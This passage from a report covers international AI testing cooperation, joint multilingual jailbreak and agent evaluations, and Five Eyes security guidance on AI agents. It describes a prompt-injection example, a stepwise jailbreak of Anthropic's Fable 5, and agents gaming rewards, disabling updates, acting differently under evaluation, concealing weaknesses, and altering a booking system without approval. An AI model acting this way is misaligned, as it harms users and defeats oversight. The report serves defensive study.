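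The new focus was narrower. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the institutes would promote "secure AI innovation" by working on measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The clause on the institutes does not mention joint tests, shared test results or safety. Staff exchanges, which the institutes had agreed to explore 17 months earlier, were still only an intention.

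The text states that it creates no legally binding obligations. It leaves existing agreements unchanged, including the 2024 memorandum. It would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. This condition linked the work of two testing bodies to talks about tariffs and food.

The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, said that Britain must first make "substantial progress" on trade, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. American officials were reportedly frustrated that Britain would not relax its rules on food and industrial goods.

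Work on the US–UK tech deal restarted tentatively in February 2026 with nuclear projects, according to a Financial Times report summarised in CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts had stalled, according to a summary of the same report in *СМИ* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. In October, Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) still described the revival as partial, with the governments at odds over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The two defence ministries have begun a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), but it involves military offices rather than the institutes.

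The institutes continued joint testing after the suspension. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the AI part of the deal was apparently still stalled. They worked more closely than in 2024 by relying on the same tests, but they gave up some of the protection that a second set of tasks had provided when they tested o1.

Both governments wanted to know what a Chinese model could do, and neither had a commercial reason to protect it. Joint tests of unreleased American models are easier to block, because either the developer or the White House can keep British testers out, and both did so in September 2026.

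## Agreeing on methods: the international network of institutes

The ten members of the international network of institutes rarely meet that obstacle, because anyone can download most of the models they test together. They also share methods, whereas London and Washington exchange findings about particular models. A method includes the test questions, the settings, the instructions the model receives and the rules for scoring its answers. UK AISI could teach Kenyan testers how to count the steps an agent completes in a simulated break-in without telling them that an unreleased American model completes all 32.

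The network mainly shares methods. They are usually safer to share than findings, but they help only a government that has testers, computing power and access to the model. A government without these would get more from findings.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the European Union announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that they wanted an international network of institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps they might take together: sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks; monitoring harms and incidents; exchanging tests and datasets or building them jointly; and promoting good research security.

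Institutes and government offices launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed there but are not separate members of the network.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets out four areas of work. Members plan to share the most relevant results of their research, build common practices for testing, find shared ways to interpret tests, and give countries at all levels of development access to information and tools. Testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of members' own evaluations. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four plans, so each institute can choose what to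 withhold. Like the summary of the US–UK memorandum, the mission statement doesn't require members to say when they have withheld something. The four areas don't include monitoring incidents.

The statement names no chair and sets no voting rule. In practice, members publish the points they all accept and list the rest as open questions. The network has no authority to approve a model for release, make a company hand one over or require a member to disclose anything. After its second exercise, it warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was safe to release.

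A week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether this cooperation might suffer, since Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit models for testing and the future of the American institute was uncertain.

### The pilot of 2024

Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model. They used old public tests on which models already scored close to the maximum, because they wanted to learn how to test together. Their specialists met weekly in October and November.

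One test consisted of school mathematics problems. In another, the model read a passage and responded to questions about it, some of which the passage did not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published each institute's scores.

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
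| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The three institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two small settings. One determined how the scoring program extracted the final answer from the model's text, and the other limited the length of the model's response. The American institute had reported a margin of error of half a point, which accounts for chance but not for differences in how institutes set up a test.

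The gap of more than nine points on the reading test came from a choice of instructions, not an error. The Americans had spent extra time finding the instructions that got the best performance from the model, while the British had used basic ones. The American score is a better guide to what a skilled user could achieve, and the British score may be closer to ordinary use. But if two governments had published these figures for two different models, readers would have thought one model was clearly better.

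The American institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, so the members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages in February 2025

In the second exercise, members translated up to 699 English prompts into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes who knew each language graded them again.

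Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85 per cent of the time on average, and the other's 74 per cent. The report does not identify which model got which score, so a bank in Nairobi choosing between them could use its testing methods but could not tell which model had done worse.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

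The grading model's ratings differed from the human graders' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one prompt, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model being tested explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grading model rated this answer acceptable, but the human grader did not.

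Canadian reviewers noticed an error in one of the test prompts. It assumed that T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" was still in copyright, but the copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped someone copy the poem there would do no harm. Institutes that all worked under the same copyright law might never have noticed the error.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also summarises the hacking part of the exercise. UK AISI ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on a benchmark France had developed for internal use. It recorded about 800 attempts on the first and 130,000 on the second. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time, members agreed on the instructions for the model beforehand, which made their review faster. France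 also gave another government the questions from an internal test, which goes further than describing a method.

### Agents in July 2025

The network published its third exercise when members met in Vancouver in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as taking part in the exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two groups of tests on AI agents.

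Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others contained a hidden risk, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. A large closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and a smaller model with published weights passed 23 per cent.

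These scores measure competence as well as safety. Graders could fail an agent on a harmless task because it could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Translation added more failures, because translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to recognise it. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret.

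A tester who saw only the scores could also mistake an agent's lack of skill for a safeguard. Canadian testers found that both agents often finished a harmful task in English but only partly finished it in Farsi, because more of their tools failed. The testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

Grading by machine worked even less well for agents than for conversations. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The team also had to rewrite its instructions to the graders, because the first version described only ways to fail and led the graders to fail some successful runs. The institutes' chapters don't always match. The Canadian chapter gives the large model's English pass rate as 57 per cent, and the French chapter gives it as 60.

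Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office, whose role the Commission described in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They used Intercode, a public set of 79 easier tasks, and a version of Cybench that the US centre had adapted and published, though it did not take part in the tests. All three began with the same settings and ten attempts at each task, then varied one setting at a time. The results therefore show how much each setting mattered, but not how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had chosen its own settings.

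The choice of test mattered most. With standard instructions, one model, Model E, solved 67.5 per cent of Intercode but only 10.5 per cent of Cybench. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, although Model E had reached the 2.5 million limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently, and less than a year later Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. The advice to check where extra tokens stop helping can stay useful for years, even though the number found in these tests was soon out of date.

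By dividing up the transcripts and reading them, several institutes found errors in a public test's design that a small group might have missed. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. Problems with files or software appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's.

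The institutes missed a mistake in their own report. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The detailed analysis shows that raising it hurt Model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings, and had little effect on Model F. The list of key findings has the two models the wrong way round, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Because the network concealed the models' names, an outsider can't easily rerun the test to settle which version is right.

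None of this checking required secrecy, since nearly all the tests were public and the network published what it learned. The exercises support the idea that a few institutes with different languages and laws can find many of the errors in a test, but they provide little evidence about whether the same institutes could be trusted with a dangerous result.

Some members have continued this work in pairs. After agents had difficulty avoiding data leaks in the third exercise, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a further test of how agents leak data during ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

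### A new name and a coordinator

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and the network was then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's changing priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The government also argued that public trust is vital to AI adoption.

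The network dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The timing fits a sceptic's view that the members were following London and Washington, which had both removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year. The United States had stayed out of the July exercise, but the US centre hosted the San Diego meeting in December. The centre has since said that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for rigorous measurement, according to NIST.

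The official explanation has some substance, though, because the new name describes what the members were already doing. All three exercises had been about measurement, and the pilot's purpose was to learn about procedure rather than to produce safety results. But the new name also makes it harder to ask why the members do so little of the other work mentioned in earlier statements, such as comparing remedies (San Francisco) or monitoring incidents (Seoul).

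UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed after San Diego. Testers should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they design it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the set-up to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
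- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and how far they apply outside the test
- consider different languages and cultures

The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, what testers should do first when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it, or what to share and what to keep back. On sharing, UK AISI noted that openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability, though this is less of a concern for public benchmarks.

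### The guidance of July 2026

The network finished its first best practice document, on automated evaluations of large language models, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines these evaluations as repeatable tests that score each answer without direct human judgment, often with another language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside testers it expects businesses and governments to rely on.

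UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) divides the guidance into four parts, most of which address problems that arose in the joint exercises. The first covers how to define an evaluation's aim and choose suitable tests. The second covers how to make results comparable by attending to the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, which caused the gaps in 2024. The third covers how to draw out a model's abilities in repeated rounds, and the fourth covers logs, debugging and the practical work of running a test. The guidance builds on a NIST publication, so the United States has influenced the common method even though it missed the largest exercise.

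The network's own evidence gives the most reason for caution about automated scoring, because its grading models often disagreed with humans in Japanese, in Telugu and in tests of agents. Members left most of the work on agents to later guidance.

Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union's AI Office each wrote an essay for a series on good practice in evaluation. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use products built on models, but researchers have mostly tested the models themselves. The French institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision. They can then start with light tests and test further only where they find a signal.

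The Canadian institute's essay *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's industry ministry, says evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result, and should always state a test's purpose and method. But it says they should withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, along with details of jailbreaks, both to prevent misuse and to stop developers' models from learning the answers. UK AISI calls the essay a case for "maximum transparency", with these exceptions. Sharing within a restricted group would be most useful for the withheld results, but the network still has to decide which members may see them.

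### Agreements between pairs of governments

Britain has made closer arrangements with some members than with the network as a whole. Narayan and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, signed the UK–Australia memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two countries' institutes will track how the most advanced systems could help attackers and defenders in cyber security and will study emerging risks together. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, UK AISI shares "best practice" through the network and its other partnerships, and will also share research findings and information on what models can do with Australia.

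Canada has had a similar partnership with Britain since May 2024. Under that agreement, UK AISI promised to share its priority access to a British computing facility for joint research, according to ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The two institutes also signed a $1 million partnership in July 2025 to fund alignment work, as the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records.

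In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She wanted them to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. She insisted that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, where five companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, as Reuters reported. Germany, though, is not a member of the network. Middle powers can pool their testers and agree on tests, but they still depend on American companies for access to the strongest closed models.

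### Whether ten members could share more

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tentatively argues that it is in the interest of the UK and US institutes to share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. The two institutes are unusual in having frontier AI companies in their jurisdictions, so they know things the other members would struggle to learn themselves.

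Security is a strong reason for withholding results. The Five Eyes have shared rules for handling classified material since the 1940s, while the San Francisco statement mentions neither clearances nor classified material. An institute that sent a working jailbreak to all the other members would be relying on the member with the weakest security. Unequal staffing makes this harder. Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). A member that borrows experts has to get them security clearances too, or exclude them from the work it needs them for.

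Developers might object even if every member were secure, because the European Commission enforces the EU's AI law against some developers. A company that expected its test results to reach a regulator would have good reason to share less.

The smaller members can trade knowledge of local languages and services that an institute in London or Washington would find hard to replace. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, with references to the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and Canada supplied the Farsi readers who saw why the agents looked safer than they were. That knowledge matters to findings as much as to methods, because a jailbreak that fails in English may work in Kiswahili.

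Models with published weights would be the easiest place to start sharing findings, because no developer can withdraw access and any member can repeat the test. But in July 2026, about two weeks after the network met in Seoul, Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 without the other eight members.

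## Published joint guidance: what the Five Eyes security agencies say about AI

A month before Britain and the United States published their assessment of Kimi K3, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) publicly warned business leaders that the most advanced AI models would transform both cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. They named no model, gave no test results and did not explain how they arrived at that estimate.

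Joint guidance is advice that agencies of several governments agree on and publish together. The agencies exchange secrets under originator control, but publish the advice without the evidence behind it.

### The agencies and how they differ from the AI institutes

Six agencies signed the June statement, and five are signals intelligence agencies or parts of one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, belongs to GCHQ, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate. The sixth is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body. The other American signatory, the NSA, protects the government's most sensitive networks as well as collecting signals intelligence.

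The AI institutes test models, whereas the cyber security agencies mostly advise organisations on defending their computers. UK AISI might report that a model can take over a small company's network, and the National Cyber Security Centre would tell small companies how to make that harder. The agencies also help victims after an attack, so they learn what real attackers do with AI, which an institute can only simulate.

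Security agencies and AI institutes sometimes write guidance together. The NSA and CISA helped the US centre write its October 2026 practices for responding to AI incidents, which draw on the centre's experience of testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Private companies and researchers in an American consortium gave feedback, but the three agencies listed no ally as a co-author.

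### The documents, 2023 to 2026

The security agencies have published at least eight joint documents on AI. Some have signatories from outside the Five Eyes, and one lacks a Five Eyes member.

| Date | Document | Lead agency | Countries that signed | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with CISA | All five, among 18 countries | Developers of AI systems |
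| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Signals Directorate | All five, with Germany, Japan and others | Organisations that use AI |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | All five | Organisations that run AI systems built by others |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | Four of the five; Canada is missing | Organisations that train or run AI systems |
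| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate | All five, with Germany and the Netherlands | Owners of computers that control physical equipment |
| 1 May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate | All five | Developers, sellers and users of AI agents |
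| 22 June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | None named | All five | Executives and boards |
| 22 October 2026 | *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | All five, though the NSA did not sign | Organisations that pay for AI by use |

The October document shows that joint guidance can cover a subject as ordinary as managing AI tokens. Organisations usually pay for AI services by the token, and *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) notes that token use can grow quickly if nobody watches it. An attacker can make a company's AI system process long, pointless requests until the company runs out of tokens or money. The agencies advise companies to reserve tokens for cyber defence and to slow down routine work, such as drafting emails, when demand peaks. Operators of critical infrastructure should also keep manual methods ready, according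 to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*.

American agencies also publish AI warnings without their allies. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory, listed in NSA (2026), accusing Chinese AI companies of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale.

### Running a model securely: the guidance of April 2024

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) was the first publication from the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The NSA meant it for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security*. But it is useful to any organisation that runs an externally developed AI system on its own premises or in a private cloud. It does not apply to organisations that use an AI system run by another company, which excludes most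 chatbot customers.

Suppose an electricity company downloads a model and builds an agent with it. The agent reads fault reports, looks up equipment records and schedules repair crews. The company runs the model on its own servers, so the guidance applies.

The deployment environment is the hardware, software and network around the model. The company should identify and protect the boundary between the AI system and the rest of its network. It should ask the model's developer for a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. Whoever is responsible for the company's cyber security should also be responsible for the AI system's. The model should run in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that limits what it can reach, and the firewall should admit only approved connections. The guidance tells organisations to assume that an attacker will get in or already has, so the company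 needs a way to cut all incoming connections to the model in an emergency.

The agencies regard model weights as especially valuable because producing them takes expensive computing power, large amounts of data and skilled research. The company should store the weights in a separate, highly restricted part of its network, or in a device built to guard secret keys. Only a few people should have access, and none should be able to use it alone. The system should also return no more data than a task requires, because attackers can sometimes use a model's answers to reconstruct what it learned in training.

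If the electricity company uses a model whose weights are already public, a thief gains little by copying them. The company would have more to lose if it had trained the model further on records of its own power network. In either case, someone who altered the weights could change how the agent behaves.

Validation means checking that a model is authentic and works as intended. A digital signature shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The guidance warns organisations not to run an imported model on their main network straight away. The electricity company should first inspect it in a separate zone, scan it for malicious code and try to attack it. The company should repeat the full evaluation whenever it installs a new version, and be able to return quickly to the last version that worked.

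People and other programs send requests to the model through its interfaces. The company should verify who sends each request, encrypt the connection and screen the input. Screening helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, someone could report a fallen power line and add a sentence telling the agent to send every repair crew to the wrong town.

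Monitoring should cover the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors, with automatic alerts when something looks wrong. A burst of repetitive requests may come from a program probing for weaknesses. The company should also watch for unauthorised changes to the model's settings.

Very little of this guidance is specific to AI. The agencies linked many of its measures to a list of basic security goals that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation.

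### Five kinds of risk from agents: the guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they act on their own. The NSA announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and NCSC-NZ and CISA released it on 1 May (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026; CISA, 2026).

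The main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and should never give them broad access to critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. The electricity company could let its agent draft schedules for repair crews, but should not let it switch power lines on and off.

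If its managers connected the agent to the switches anyway, to restore power faster after storms, the company would face all five categories of risk the guidance describes.

Privilege risks arise from what an agent has permission to do. If the agent uses a single account for email, schedules and switches, an attacker who compromises a minor tool it relies on, such as a weather service, may be able to cut off a whole district. The logs would show only that a trusted agent had acted. Security specialists call an agent tricked in this way a "confused deputy". The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs. An agent should receive temporary credentials for important actions and should never be able to extend its own permissions.

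Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in setting up the system. If the company checks permissions only when the agent starts, a contractor who loses the right to operate switches may still be able to operate them until someone restarts the agent. If the office and control networks are poorly separated, an intruder can move from one to the other. The company should check permission at every request, divide the network into isolated parts, verify where outside components come from and restrict the agent to an approved list of tools.

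Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its designers didn't intend. In the agencies' example, an agent with the goal of keeping a computer system running disables security updates because they require a restart. An agent that the electricity company rewards for ending power cuts quickly might mark faults as repaired before the crews have finished. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, or conceal weaknesses they have found. They recommend testing for such loopholes, giving the agent explicit rules about what it must not do, and requiring a person to approve any action that would be costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

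Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. If one agent misreads a sensor and reports that a line has no power, a second agent may accept this and send a crew to work on a live line. The company should separate high-risk agents from the others and check critical information against more than one source. An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person. Limits on computing power would also help contain a fault that makes agents send each other endless requests.

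Accountability risks make it hard to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. After an accident with a live line, investigators would have to work out whether the sensor, the first agent or the second was at fault. They might not be able to reproduce the error, because an agent can respond differently to the same instruction. The agencies recommend recording all exchanges between agents in one log that the agents can't alter, and deciding clearly in advance who answers for mistakes. They concede that complete logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful parts are hard to find.

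The agencies tell organisations to keep agents on low-risk tasks, but they also explain at length how people should supervise agents that take high-impact actions. A cautious electricity company mainly needs the first piece of advice. The detailed controls are for companies that give agents riskier tasks, and the agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence.

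The guidance also shows how much the agencies depend on the kind of work AI institutes do. Current evaluations of AI agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and may miss important security problems, so the agencies ask researchers to develop better evaluations and share their findings. The NSA and CISA co-wrote that request about a month before the US centre had to stop publishing its assessments.

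### The June 2026 warning

In their three-page statement of 22 June, the agencies asked executives to reduce the number of systems that attackers can reach, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer receive updates, tighten control over who has access, and prepare for a breach. The agencies wrote that these actions are "not new" but have become urgent, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that exploits it.

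An electricity company would find the second and third requests hardest. It may keep control equipment for decades, and it can't restart a substation's computers whenever a supplier issues an update. The agencies said that delay increases the risk for operational systems with long update cycles, but they did not discuss the risk of updating too quickly.

That risk became visible in November, after researchers used AI tools to find ways to exploit serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), a digest of press reports, cites Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton's account that an internal NSA network went down after staff patched the PHP flaws. Wall Street executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems.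 The agencies may still have been right to ask for speed, since leaving the flaws open could have been worse. But companies that install updates quickly also have to test them quickly, and the June statement gives no guidance on how to do that.

### What readers can and cannot check

Joint guidance reaches people whom a restricted group could never warn individually. The April 2024 document is marked so that recipients can share it without restriction. Attackers learn little from such guidance. The agentic guidance, for example, uses invented incidents and refers readers to existing public catalogues for details of known attacks.

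Readers can also judge much of the advice on its merits. The electricity company doesn't need secret intelligence to see that an agent without access to its switches can't easily be used to turn off the power. But the company will find it much harder to judge how urgent the danger is. Replacing old control systems this year rather than over the next decade would be very expensive, and in the June statement the agencies ask the board to trust them on the timing.

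The six signatories exchange intelligence and may all rely on the same report, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. But readers could compare the June estimate with the results UK AISI had already published for Mythos Preview and earlier models. Those results gave the board an independent reason to believe that AI was getting better at hacking very quickly, though they didn't show what criminals were doing.

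CISA published less evidence for an alert it issued on 30 November with help from Canada. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warned of programs, such as one called ARTEX, in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out that CISA did not give the number of incidents or identify the federal agencies. An electricity company can't tell from the alert whether attackers had hit two power companies or fifty. CISA could have published a total without naming any victim.

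The agencies don't explain in the public documents why they leave out their evidence. They probably want to protect sources and victims, and originator control may stop them from publishing what a partner supplied. A short list of recommendations is also easier for five governments to agree on than an account of secret reports.

### Uptake and criticism

Most of the evidence that anyone uses the guidance comes from the agencies themselves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security put an edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on its website in July 2026, in English and French. The same month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations that use AI agents for cyber defence to read the guidance. In August it applied the guidance to a case that ABC News had reported a day earlier. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes had changed the booking system without approval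 and removed another customer from a waiting list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agency identified this as the kind of unintended behaviour it had warned about in May. This suggests that the guidance's categories are useful for describing incidents, but not that they have prevented any.

Governments could make the advice mandatory. Congress has told the Pentagon to base its coming security rules for AI suppliers on existing documents as far as it can, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the agentic guidance may influence those rules (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). The firm also cites a Gartner finding that only 13 per cent of organisations think they have adequate governance for their AI agents. A later survey would be needed to show whether the guidance has changed that figure.

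Attacks have continued since the June warning. In late November 2026 Canada discovered a breach of the online system through which companies apply for permits to export military goods. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, and the government suspected that the attackers had used AI, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. In Australia, the Signals Directorate sent more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity in a year, up 80 per cent (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*). Organisations may have ignored the advice, attackers may have become more active, or the Australians may have got better at detecting them, so these figures do not show that the advice failed. But the Canadian case shows that a government can help write such advice and still suffer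 a serious breach.

One criticism of the guidance is that it is too general. The Australian agency describes the agentic guidance as material "of a general nature", and it contains dozens of recommendations with little indication of which a small company should adopt first. The agencies have a reasonable answer, since they regard AI systems as ordinary computer systems with some added dangers and want organisations to protect them within their existing security programmes. CISA wrote in November that the new attack programs exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and on a larger scale. If that is right, an organisation that has neglected the basics gains more from hearing them again than from a secret report about a new model.

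Speed may still make some of the familiar advice inadequate. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that better detection will not be enough, because an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system may take an hour. He also thinks obscurity no longer protects organisations, since agents are cheap enough to examine everyone closely. He wants organisations to remove every service, connection and account that they can't justify keeping. This extends the agencies' advice to limit what attackers can reach. The electricity company would have to ask whether its repair agent needs an internet connection at all.

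The agencies have also been slower than some companies. CISA's November alert links to a Microsoft article on the spread of ARTEX, published on 6 November, more than three weeks earlier, and to an FBI warning from 13 November. Britain, Canada, Switzerland and Ireland issued their own alerts, and Help Net Security found that most of the advice was the same. Because the agencies acted separately, each could publish without waiting for the others to agree on a text.

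## Depending on an ally for access: the dispute of 2026

American companies build most of the models UK AISI needs to test, so it can't rely on domestic material as CISA could when it wrote its November alert from attacks on American networks. The US government interfered with UK AISI's access to these models twice in 2026, in June by legal order and in September by a request to the developers.

An institute with access to a model can choose its own tests, vary the settings, repeat doubtful runs and read what the model did at each step. If it only receives a partner's results, it can check the arithmetic and whether the conclusions follow, but it can't find out whether better instructions would have raised the score or whether the partner left out a test that went badly.

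The June order came after US officials heard that researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Outsiders needed access to the model to check this claim. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research paper behind the claim, described the paper in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers had given Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, working by hand and in several steps. Moussouris considered the requests defensive.

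An allied government that heard only that someone had jailbroken Fable 5 could not have judged whether she or the American officials were right. Testers with access could have given Fable 5 and an older model the same requests and compared the answers. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

### June: the ban on foreign nationals

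Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and was available to far fewer customers. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release.

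On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic by letter to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

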